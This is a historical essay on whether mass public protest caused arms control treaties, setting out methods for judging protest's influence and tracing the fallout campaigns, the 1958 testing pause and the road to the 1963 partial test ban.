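# Mass public protest as a driver of arms control agreements

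## What it means to say that protest caused a treaty

Arms control agreements between states limit or ban weapons, or their testing, deployment or use. Governments negotiate them through specialists, mostly in private. Yet large public campaigns accompanied several of the best known: the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, and the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Many people credit the campaigns with the treaties. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, calls a massive grassroots movement the "missing ingredient" in the usual explanation of nuclear restraint. Others credit presidents or the balance of forces.

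In this argument, a movement is sustained, organised public campaigning outside government, including street protest. Mass protest means demonstrations, petitions and similar acts by large numbers of people, as distinct from lobbying by specialists.

To say that protest caused a treaty is to make a claim about what would probably have happened without the protest. Nobody can observe that, and the order of events is weak evidence for it. Suppose a country is building a new missile. In January the finance minister persuades the cabinet, in a closed meeting, that the missile costs too much and that the country should offer to trade it away in the autumn. In May half a million people march against the missile. In October the government proposes talks, and a year later it signs a treaty. The cabinet made its decision four months before the march, but a newspaper reader, who knew nothing of the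 January meeting, would conclude that the march had caused the treaty.

In a variant of this case, the cabinet agrees in January to trade the missile away but plans to delay the offer until after the next election. In June, the march prompts it to make the offer sooner. The march then caused the October talks, though still not the decision to give up the missile. It may also have caused the treaty, if the next government would have kept the missile.

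### The stages of an agreement

A treaty results from a chain of decisions, and protest can affect one of them without affecting the others. First, the issue has to reach the agenda, the short list of matters that a head of government decides. The governments then have to open talks, and each has to settle on a proposal. Negotiators have to agree on terms, and they often get stuck on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. Finally, the signed treaty needs ratification, the domestic approval that makes it binding, which in the United States takes two thirds of the senators voting. A government can also declare a moratorium, a pause without a treaty, either alone or in parallel with others.

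In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), Jeffrey Knopf reviews his research on which of these stages American protest has influenced. Knopf, a political scientist, campaigned as a student for the nuclear freeze, a proposed halt to the arms race by both superpowers, and later wrote his doctorate on whether such campaigning had made any difference. He finds that protest matters most at the agenda stage, where it can press the government to do something about the danger of nuclear war or draw attention to one particular arms control proposal over others. Once serious negotiation begins, protest has little influence over the details, at least in the Cold War talks between Washington and Moscow. It can matter again at ratification, when groups that support the treaty help a president who shares their view win Senate approval.

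Thomas Graham, in *The Politics of Failure* (1989), disagrees with Knopf about the negotiation stage. Graham compared more than 500 opinion surveys with the record of four American arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980, and concluded that public opinion had an important effect at every stage, including negotiation. He also adds implementation as a stage after ratification, since governments do not always carry out what they have agreed. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Graham was measuring opinion and Knopf was measuring protest. Negotiators may well consider what voters and senators will accept even when nobody is protesting about details such as the permitted number of launchers.

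Public pressure can also work against a treaty. Perkovich and Acton (2010) warn in *The Role of the Public* that public opinion could slow disarmament rather than speed it up. The history of SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, supports their warning. By Graham's account, the specialists who ran the negotiation ignored advice from the government's own opinion experts to consider the public from the start. Public support then fell as the president became less popular and the right wing of the Republican Party campaigned against the agreement. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran ended any chance that the Senate would ratify it. Opponents of a treaty have an advantage in the Senate because ratification requires a two-thirds vote, so they can block it with little more than a third of the votes.

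### Knopf's routes of influence

Knopf's 1991 Stanford dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, identifies four routes of influence, or paths by which protest reaches a decision. He argues that each route works only under certain conditions, some of which follow from how it works.

The first is electoral pressure, in which activism combines with wider public opinion and politicians start to worry about votes. This requires people who never go to a march to lean the marchers' way. The issue must also be salient, meaning that people say it is among those that matter most, whichever side they take. Graham offers rough thresholds for the first requirement. Positions with less than half the public behind them rarely influence decision-makers. A popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 per cent, though doing so gives opponents an opening.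 At 60 to 69 per cent the public tends to prevail even over powerful agencies, at 70 to 79 per cent opponents stop challenging the decision, and above 80 per cent opposition collapses. These bands are only a guide, because they come from four cases in one country and Graham placed his "consensus" band near two thirds partly to match the Senate's two-thirds rule.

The second route is through debate among elites. Protest can break up the consensus behind a president's policy, or change which coalition wins in Congress. This requires elite allies, meaning legislators, officials, scientists or allied governments who press a movement's demands where decisions are made. Marco Giugni, who studies the effects of social movements, describes a more general version, in which policy change comes from a mobilised movement combined with political allies, public opinion or both. If that is right, the senators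 and the marchers may each have needed the other, so it makes little sense to ask which of them deserves the credit.

Ideas are the third route. Activists and the experts around them produce proposals, and some officials find a proposal useful in their own disputes inside the executive branch. The size of the protests may hardly matter on this route, but some official must already want something that the proposal would help to get.

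In the fourth route, protest at home interacts with the public diplomacy of foreign governments, above all the Soviet Union. A Soviet offer to stop testing, for example, is harder for Washington to reject when a large American movement is demanding the same thing. This route therefore depends on a foreign government seeing the opportunity and taking it.

Knopf's later work, a book and an article both from 1998, focuses on the narrower question of whether protest can change what a government wants. The book, *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*, builds a framework for tracing how groups in society influence a government's choice to seek cooperation on security. The article, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tests the claim statistically and finds that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks.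 This result supports a claim about the early stages, when a government decides to look for an agreement, but leaves open how often a treaty followed.

The 2018 paper groups the routes differently. It calls the electoral route the "outsider" approach and combines Congress and the bureaucracy, which the dissertation kept separate, into an "insider" approach. The foreign route changes most. In the dissertation, a foreign government's public diplomacy interacts with the movement, whereas in the 2018 paper activists form relationships with key people in the Soviet Union. For this version, Knopf cites Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a study of how networks of scientists and physicians from both blocs promoted arms control on the Soviet side.

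The paper also distinguishes the route by which protest reaches leaders from the kind of influence it has on them. That influence can be political pressure, information good enough to persuade officials, or moral argument, which Knopf sees as the main instrument of the landmine campaign. He also suggests, while calling it speculation, that protest makes leaders spend time learning what nuclear weapons do, which makes them more cautious whether or not they sign an agreement.

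### Rival explanations

Governments have many reasons to sign arms control agreements even without public protest. Six come up repeatedly, and each should leave different evidence in the historical record.

- A leader's own convictions. If these did the work, private papers should show the aim before the movement grew. The complication is that protest can act on convictions too: Knopf cites some evidence that the freeze movement drew out a latent anti-nuclear streak in Ronald Reagan.
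- Strategic parity, a rough equality of forces that leaves neither side much hope of winning a race. Talks should then follow the military balance, in quiet years as well as noisy ones.
- Cost. Treasury officials should appear early in the files, and the weapons that governments give up should be the ones they were struggling to pay for.
- A crisis that frightens leaders. Positions should shift soon after it, including in a country that has no movement.
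- A change of leader on the other side. The new leader should accept terms that the old one refused, while the terms themselves stay much the same.
- Pressure from allies. In 1981, as History News Network recounts, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt stressed to Reagan that arms control talks were a political imperative, and Reagan publicly committed himself to pursuing them.

Allied pressure can be mistaken for a rival explanation to protest. An allied government may press for talks because protesters are pressing it, in which case protest is influencing the outcome through the ally. Only the ally's own records can show whether this happened.

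Several of these causes will often be present at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability between rivals, and advantage over the other side as three aims that lead people to favor such agreements. It argues that successful agreements have served more than one of these aims, so people who agreed on little else could back the same text. A movement that wants disarmament may therefore support the same agreement as officials who want an advantage, and the useful question is what the movement's support added.

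### What counts as evidence

Graham sets a test with three parts. Opinion and policy have to correspond, the opinion has to come before the decision, and documents have to show that policymakers knew about public opinion and took it into account. The invented missile treaty above would pass the first part and, to a reader without access to the minutes, would appear to pass the second, so only the third part would show that protest did not cause it.

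The best evidence that protest caused a treaty comes from minutes, memoranda and diaries that record internal deliberation, written before anyone knew the outcome and for readers who already knew the official line. Changes in a negotiating position are the next best evidence, if historians can date them closely. If a government drops a demand shortly after a large protest, with no new intelligence and no new offer from the other side, the protest may explain the change.

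Polls help show whether protest caused a treaty, but a poll that records which side people take may not measure how much the issue matters to them. Presidents also act on what they believe the public thinks, and Graham found that leaders mostly mistake the views of a politically active minority, less than a tenth of the public, for the views of everyone. A movement can therefore succeed by changing leaders' impression of public opinion without changing opinion itself.

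Timing is hard to interpret because policy also causes protest. Michael Heaney's *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (2024) compares party platforms with yearly counts of *New York Times* articles on anti-nuclear protest. The results fit a pattern in which the Democratic Party responds to protest while protest responds to the Republican Party. Coverage in one newspaper is a crude measure of protest, but the results are still a reason for caution about inferring cause from timing. David Meyer describes a related problem in *How to Save the World*. Movements against nuclear weapons tend to grow when experts and officials disagree and the losing side turns to the public for help. The same disagreement can then cause both the protests and the policy change, which makes the protests seem more influential than they were.

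Later statements by participants on either side are weak evidence. Meyer points out that officials would rather claim a change of policy as their own achievement than credit protesters, especially on national security. David Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024) gives an example from outside arms control. In February 2003 George W. Bush dismissed the enormous marches against invading Iraq, saying he would not be influenced by "a focus group". Yet the month before, he had told his national security adviser that they were losing the argument, and on the eve of the invasion he told two allied prime ministers that it had to start at once because public opinion would only get worse. His denial was misleading, but the example also shows that public pressure can affect policy without moving it in the direction protesters want.

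Cortright is a veteran of these campaigns, and his testimony shows why a movement's memoirs need the same caution. In 2011 a White House official called to thank him and other activists for making the withdrawal from Iraq possible, and he concluded that this was probably true. But the official worked in an office whose job was to maintain relations with groups like his. Activists can also underestimate their influence. Cortright remembers the German Greens as glum in 1987, when the superpowers agreed to scrap the missiles the party had fought, because it had failed to stop their deployment four years earlier.

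Meyer concludes that scholars should infer a protest's influence from policy changes that are hard to explain without it. Graham insists on primary documents. Meyer's method works where the archives are closed, but it depends on a thorough search for other explanations, because a historian who overlooks a cause will credit its effects to the movement. Graham's standard is better where documents exist.

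Whether a movement succeeded also depends on the goal used to judge it. Meyer notes that some opponents of missile defence in the 1960s wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence, while others hoped to end the arms race. The treaty that limited missile defences in 1972 satisfied the first group far more than the second. Movements usually ask for much more than they get, so if they are judged by whether the government met their demands, they will nearly always count as failures, even where protest changed what the government did.

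### The problem of studying only successes

People write much more about campaigns that preceded treaties than about campaigns that no treaty followed. In August 2023, Meyer reports, a peace group marched to the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The photographs show perhaps a couple of dozen people, and the federal government made no visible response. The march was too small to be a mass movement, but it is an example of the many protests that the literature leaves out. If large movements usually fail and historians study the few that succeed, protest will look far more powerful than it is. Treaties that governments concluded without public pressure also matter, because they show how much can happen without a movement.

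Knopf's dissertation examines periods when Americans were protesting and finds that the movements had an impact in every one. Without a case in which protest failed, it is hard to tell which of the conditions present produced that impact. The statistical test he added in 1998 partly addresses this problem, because it compares protest with other influences on American decisions to seek talks.

Graham deliberately included efforts that failed at different stages. International control of atomic energy, an American proposal of the late 1940s, reached the president's agenda but led to no agreement with the Soviet Union. SALT II was signed but not approved. The 1972 agreements were approved, but the United States and the Soviet Union only partly carried them out. The 1963 test ban was approved and fully carried out. This comparison can show where efforts break down, but all four had already reached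 the agenda, the stage at which Knopf thinks protest matters most. Graham's study therefore also leaves out proposals that never got that far.

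## The campaign against nuclear fallout and the 1958 testing pause

The 1963 test ban was the one complete success among Graham's four cases. It grew out of a public argument about fallout, the radioactive debris that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion. The argument took hold in 1954, and by the end of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing without a treaty. Many American records of the decision to stop are now open, so historians can compare public demands with what officials said privately to one another.

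### How fallout became a public issue

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had expected 8 megatons, largely because they had treated as inert a form of lithium that took part in the reaction. The explosion sucked up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, reproduce a military analysis from May 1954, which found that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels hazardous to human life.

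The ash fell on 236 Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. The crew came home with radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Japanese inspectors also found radioactive tuna in the markets, so people who had never been near a test had reason to worry about their food.

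Women in Japan started a petition against nuclear weapons. According to *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004), 32 million people eventually signed it, more than a third of the Japanese population. In August 1955, tens of thousands of delegates, most of them Japanese, met in Hiroshima for a world conference against atomic and hydrogen bombs.

The Western campaigns came later and were much smaller. In the 1956 presidential election the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed that the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower attacked the idea in his speeches and promised a full official answer. Time's *THE CAMPAIGN* gave several answers of its own, including that Stevenson had grossly exaggerated the danger of fallout. Stevenson lost with 42 per cent of the vote to Eisenhower's 57, though few people think the issue decided the election. His proposal turned the test ban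 into a partisan issue, which made it harder for a Republican administration to adopt.

The chemist Linus Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures against testing in 1957. About 2,000 Americans signed within weeks, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition with more than 9,000 names from 44 countries, a total that later passed 11,000. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957 and grew to 150 chapters, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. It had perhaps 25,000 members by the summer of 1958. In Britain, about 5,000 people came to the February 1958 meeting that launched the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wanted Britain to give up its bomb. Its marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people at their height, according to Wittner in Peace Magazine,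 but that was after the testing pause had begun.

### From the explosion to the bone

The campaigns concentrated on one component of fallout, strontium-90. When uranium or plutonium nuclei split, a few splits in every hundred produce an atom of mass 90, which usually begins as krypton gas and turns into strontium within minutes. By then the heavier debris has begun to condense, so much of the strontium ends up on very fine particles that travel a long way. A hydrogen bomb throws these particles into the stratosphere, above the rain. Winds spread them around the world, and over months and years they sink into the lower air, where rain washes them out.

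Some of the strontium lands on grass, and some enters the soil, where roots take it up. When cows eat the grass, most of the strontium stays out of their milk because their bodies pass it into milk less readily than calcium. But a cow grazes a large area each day and people drink a lot of milk, so some still reaches them.

The body absorbs strontium because it is chemically similar to calcium. Both elements form ions with a double positive charge, and the strontium ion is only slightly larger, so it can take the place of calcium in the mineral crystals of bone. Children take in more strontium for their size than adults do because they are building new bone. In bone, strontium-90 decays to yttrium-90, which itself decays within days. Both emit electrons that travel no more than about a centimetre in tissue, so the bone and marrow receive nearly all of the dose. This is why scientists worried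 about bone cancer and leukaemia.

To measure the contamination, chemists burned a sample of bone or milk to ash and separated out the strontium. They waited about two weeks for yttrium-90 to build up and then counted its decays. They expressed the result in "sunshine units", after Project Sunshine, a programme of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both built American bombs and reported on their safety. One unit was a trillionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, or about two decays a minute. The programme gathered bone from corpses in several countries, including those of stillborn babies. From late 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth for similar measurements.

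Scientists on the programme put the world average in human bone at about 0.12 units in late 1955. An adult skeleton holds roughly 1,000 grams of calcium, so this meant four or five decays a second in the whole body. The average was about one ten-thousandth of the limit for people who worked with radioactive materials. The AEC could truthfully call such levels low, but they were rising.

They would also take a long time to fall. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is

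(1/2)^(*t*/29).

Of the strontium-90 that fell in 1958, 89 per cent would remain after 5 years and 79 per cent after 10. When a child born that year turned 18, 65 per cent would still be in the environment. The amount would take about 96 years to fall to one tenth. Iodine-131, another dangerous component of fallout, has a half-life of 8 days, so about a thousandth of it remains after 80 days.

Continued testing made the problem worse because decay removes only about 2.4 per cent of the strontium each year. If tests added the same amount every year, the total would keep growing until it reached about 42 times that amount, when decay would offset each year's addition. Human exposure does not follow this total exactly, because strontium sinks into the soil and bone slowly replaces its minerals. Much of the strontium in milk also came from fresh deposits on leaves, so ending the tests would lower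 the amount in milk well before the strontium had decayed.

### The dispute over small doses

Nobody doubted that a large dose of radiation could kill, but scientists in the 1950s disagreed over whether very small doses did any harm. If damage is proportional to dose, no level is safe and each test causes some deaths, but if the body can repair damage below a threshold, ordinary fallout might cause none. They could not settle this by observation, because a small number of extra cancers could not be detected among the many that occur anyway.

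The AEC denied that the tests harmed health and attacked its critics, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food, as Burr and Montford point out. The physicist Edward Teller and his co-author Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight, and suggested that small doses might even be helpful. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. In a televised debate with Pauling in February 1958, Teller argued that nobody had proved the danger, and that any harm was trivial compared with that of a nuclear war, which testing helped to deter.

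Part of the dispute was over whether to describe fallout's harm as a risk to each person or as a total number of deaths. If fallout gave each person a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, the individual risk would be tiny, but it would mean 29,000 deaths among the 2.9 billion people alive in 1958. The AEC tended to cite individual risk and Pauling total deaths, so each could accuse the other of misleading the public without disputing the underlying estimate.

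In August 1958 a United Nations scientific committee took a position closer to Pauling's. It called for more research, but stated that even the smallest amounts of radiation could cause genetic damage and perhaps harm the people exposed. In a 2001 study, two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Pauling was probably right that people were dying, but Eisenhower had to decide long before anyone could produce such an estimate.

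### What Americans told the pollsters

Two Gallup polls taken a year apart appear to show a collapse in support for stopping the tests. *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a later press release from an advocacy group called the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, includes both polls.

| Date | Question | Stop | Do not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1957 | Should the US agree to stop if all other nations, including Russia, agree to stop? | 64% | 28% |
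| April 1958 | Should the US stop making tests? | 28% | 60% |

The difference in wording could account for most of the change. The first question made an American halt conditional on every other country's, while the second did not mention other countries, and many people probably took it to mean stopping alone. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had also made Americans fear Soviet technology, and the two polls cannot separate its effect from that of the wording. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would accept a mutual halt but opposed a unilateral one, so the president was not defying most voters by continuing to test in the spring of 1958.

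### Why Eisenhower stopped the tests

Dwight Eisenhower may not have needed much persuading. *Review of Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* (Snead, 2008) summarises a book by the historian Benjamin Greene, who finds that Eisenhower was strongly committed to a test ban from at least 1954. In Greene's account, the main obstacle was Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, who kept almost all dissenting scientific opinion away from the president. Eisenhower began to hear from scientists who favoured a ban only when he created a White House science advisory committee after Sputnik.

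Wittner, by contrast, describes an Eisenhower who took office in 1953 with no interest in arms control and changed course because of the outcry over hydrogen bomb tests. The dates fit both accounts. According to an official *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), an AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, suggested a moratorium on large tests on 5 February 1954, more than three weeks before Bravo, so the idea existed inside the government before the protests. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, took a similar proposal to the president only in early April, about when the Indian prime minister publicly called for a halt. Eisenhower discussed the tests partly as a problem of reputation from the start. In May he told the National Security Council that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot, and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks,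 saber-rattlers and warmongers".

On 24 March 1958 Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce a two-year halt to nuclear testing, to begin after Hardtack, a test series about to start in the Pacific. Intelligence analysts expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt within days, and Dulles wanted to act first. His *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records that the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strauss strongly opposed the proposal, and it was dropped. A week later Khrushchev announced a halt, just after the Soviet Union had finished a long series of tests. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but the Federation of American Scientists reported enthusiasm for it in Japan and India.

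By August 1958, Dulles had won the debate over a testing pause. He was still making the same argument about world opinion, so something else that had changed must help explain why he won.

One change was that in April the president's science advisers concluded that an inspected halt after Hardtack would be in America's military interest. They reasoned that the United States was ahead in warhead design and that further testing on both sides would mostly help the Soviet Union catch up. This judgement was contested. Only weeks before, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had failed to agree on whether stopping would be a net military gain. Still, Dulles no longer had to argue for a halt on public-relations grounds against the united advice of the experts.

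The Hardtack tests then left the United States with less to lose by stopping. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, by Dulles's assistant Joseph Greene (1958), records that on 10 July Eisenhower expected to have to make a "political decision" soon and was inclined to tell the AEC to add any tests it really needed to the current series. In August, Keeny forwarded a White House science office paper judging that Hardtack had met essentially all the important military requirements (*Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*).

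Britain had its own tests to finish, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, would not give up testing unless the Americans shared their weapons data. Congress changed the law to permit this in July. Macmillan still asked for a postponement in August, and Eisenhower replied that the announcement was politically necessary.

The last change came from Geneva, where scientists from both blocs spent the summer working out how to detect secret tests. They agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The US government had insisted that the talks did not commit it to anything. Quarles, who wanted to go on testing, told his colleagues that in practice they did, because the United States had agreed to discuss inspection and could hardly refuse to stop testing if the experts found a workable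 system.

He said this at a meeting shortly before 10 August, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* is the best single piece of evidence about the decision. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, proposed a compromise under which the United States would test underground without limit, or above ground within a cap on fallout. This would have largely answered the complaint about strontium-90. Dulles replied that it was inadequate to the international situation. James Killian, the president's science adviser, agreed that the problem was "not one of radiation hazard". Fallout had turned people abroad against testing, but by 1958 officials believed that cleaner tests would no longer satisfy them.

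Dulles worried mostly about foreign opinion. According to the minutes enclosed with his *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), he warned in April that the United States might lose Japan, West Germany and Britain within a few years unless it made some move towards reducing arms, and he spoke of popular pressure for disarmament in Germany. In August he added that the Japanese government could not stand with Washington on testing, and that the governments likely to come to power in London and Bonn would not either. He thought isolation a greater danger than a massive atomic attack, so long as America could retaliate. Strauss had doubted in April that a halt would win much goodwill, since earlier gestures had not. The minutes of the two meetings record no mention of SANE or Pauling.

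This is good evidence that protest worked through allied governments. It is much weaker evidence that American protest had an effect, though it does not rule that out. Wittner quotes Dulles worrying, on another occasion, about losing "the support of a large part of our own people", and in May 1958 the AEC's advisers warned of a crisis over testing because of widespread public uneasiness, according to a note to one of Dulles's memoranda. But what Dulles said in these meetings relates more directly to the 32 million signatures in Japan than to SANE's 150 chapters.

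Khrushchev's halt to testing also mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the protests. It embarrassed Washington because so many people already wanted the tests to end. If the public had not feared fallout, Eisenhower could probably have ignored the halt, as he ignored other Soviet proposals. But the protests had brought no result since 1954, and they might have continued that way for some time if Khrushchev had not acted. Dulles might well have lost again in August if the science advisers had sided with Strauss or if Hardtack had failed. Most likely, public hostility to testing gave Eisenhower a reason to stop, and the advisers and the completed tests weakened the Pentagon's objections enough for him to do so.

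On 22 August, the day after the Geneva experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same. Two days before the announcement, he had told Strauss that the AEC's position was flawed because it offered only an endless arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then hurried through more tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union, which had abandoned its own halt, carried out two more in the first days of November.

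### Three years without tests

The pause lasted more than a year, although the talks soon stalled over inspection. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data from their underground tests showed explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought. The Soviet delegation's objection was partly justified, because the Air Force office responsible for the analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The error stayed hidden for years because the office's work was secret.

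McCone used the new data to press again for a ban that would still allow underground testing. Dulles told him that this was politically impossible. He said the United States had to keep asking for a complete ban, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept it, or take the blame when the talks failed. Fear of public opinion thus held the government to a position that its technical experts had begun to doubt. Eisenhower moved partway towards McCone's position in April by offering to start with a ban on atmospheric tests, but Khrushchev rejected the offer in favour of a complete ban.

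At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. The two sides came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit disappeared.

John F. Kennedy inherited the moratorium and the Pentagon's demands to end it when he became president in January 1961. Time's *The Atom* reported that officials who opposed new tests that summer feared fallout less than an international political disaster for the country that broke the pause. Some of them thought unaligned countries would be quicker to condemn the United States than the Soviet Union, because the Americans had taken their complaints seriously in the past.

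Khrushchev was under pressure from his military and in the middle of a confrontation over West Berlin. In July 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note arguing against new tests. Khrushchev rebuked Sakharov in front of the other guests at a dinner, telling him to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere on 1 September.

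## The 1963 test ban: what protest contributed and what it did not

Kennedy answered the Soviet tests within two weeks by resuming American tests underground. The American public had already approved of testing by two to one in a Gallup poll that July, according to the JFK Library, but Kennedy worried more about opinion abroad. According to documents that Burr and Montford published, he had told the National Security Council in early August that the United States should resume testing fairly soon, but that "the UN problem is a serious one".

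Khrushchev removed that problem by testing first. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which each country would police with its own instruments. The Soviet Union went on testing, and Kennedy ordered the American tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion. Khrushchev formally rejected the proposal four days later. In three months the Soviet Union carried out 31 tests, including a 50-megaton bomb on 30 October, the largest ever exploded.

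### Women Strike for Peace

On 22 September 1961 Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator, invited a few women to her home in Washington. Several of them belonged to SANE and found its male leaders too slow. They called on women across the country to strike for one day, 1 November, and spread the call by telephone and chain letter. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) points out that this figure became part of the group's legend, but Amy Swerdlow, a member who later wrote the group's history, could not verify it. Ploughshares Fund's *Banding Together for a Nuclear Test Ban* reports that 1,500 women walked to the Washington Monument while Kennedy watched from the White House.

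The strike became a lasting network called Women Strike for Peace. Its members described themselves as ordinary housewives and came to demonstrations in hats and white gloves, with their children. They campaigned mainly against fallout in milk. They called for boycotts of fresh milk, explained how to use powdered milk instead, and in one campaign urged people to threaten to cancel their deliveries unless the milk was decontaminated. They constantly visited members of Congress, and in 1962 about 50 of them went to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

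Women Strike for Peace kept no membership list, so anti-communist investigators, who had already damaged SANE, had little to seize. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of the women in December 1962, supporters filled the room with children and handed the witnesses roses. Blanche Posner told the congressmen that mothers putting out breakfast saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 as well as cereal and milk. The hearing embarrassed the committee and strengthened the group.

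The protests did not stop the American tests. Linus Pauling wrote to Kennedy in January and March 1962, urging him not to resume testing in the atmosphere, as the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History* recounts. Kennedy resumed the tests on 25 April. That weekend Pauling picketed the White House and then went inside for a dinner in honour of Nobel Prize winners.

Kennedy did consider the likely public reaction when he planned the tests. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the new AEC chairman, advised him to approve atmospheric tests while the Soviet series was still under way, because opposition might be much more severe later. The following April, Kennedy worried that a test in Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph, and he wanted it at the end of the series. He tried to limit public hostility, but it was not strong enough to change his decision to test. The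 United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### The argument over inspections

The movement and, officially, both governments wanted an end to all tests, but the governments could not agree on how to tell a secret underground explosion from an earthquake. American planners wanted to visit the sites of about a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, or roughly 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By then Washington regarded eight to ten as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

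A simple calculation shows how much the number mattered. Suppose that there are 100 unexplained tremors a year, that *k* of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose *v* sites at random. Their chance of visiting at least one of the secret tests is roughly

1 − (1 − *v*/100)^*k*.

If a cheater conducts five tests, 20 visits give a 67 per cent chance of reaching one of them, six visits 27 per cent and three visits 14 per cent. Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious sites. Even so, neither three nor six visits would have caught most cheating. The American case for a small quota rested on deterrence, because a government might not risk even a modest chance of exposure.

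Protest had little effect on two obstacles to a complete test ban, Khrushchev's resistance to inspection and the American military's opposition. Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors in the country. He told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection were trying to introduce spies, and in his memoirs he wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that superiority required energetic testing "in all environments". Their public opposition would probably have defeated a complete ban in the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted six inspections.

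### From the missile crisis to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis gave both leaders a reason, unrelated to fallout, to want an agreement. They began to exchange private letters about a test ban, but the talks stalled again over inspections.

Norman Cousins, who edited the literary magazine *Saturday Review* and had helped found SANE, then became a go-between. In December 1962 he went to Moscow for the Vatican to seek the release of a Ukrainian archbishop, and Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that Washington sincerely wanted better relations. When Cousins returned in April 1963, Khrushchev complained of bad faith. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections because he understood that three would satisfy the Americans, who then asked for eight. Cousins told Kennedy that this was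 an honest misunderstanding and urged him to break the deadlock with a speech about peace.

Most of this story comes from Cousins's own memoir, *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), so it needs the caution due any participant's account, though Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, also acknowledged Cousins's suggestions. If the story is broadly right, the movement had influence here through one well-connected man with a useful proposal, which fits the route Knopf describes for ideas. The size of the protests hardly mattered, except that Cousins's place in SANE may have made Khrushchev more willing to trust him.

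In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and Soviet radio broadcast all of it in translation.

The talks began in mid-July 1963 and took twelve days. Averell Harriman, for the United States, and Lord Hailsham, for Britain, gave only polite attention to Khrushchev's wish for a non-aggression pact and concentrated on a treaty that would still allow underground tests. Khrushchev had refused such a treaty when Washington proposed it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but this time he accepted.

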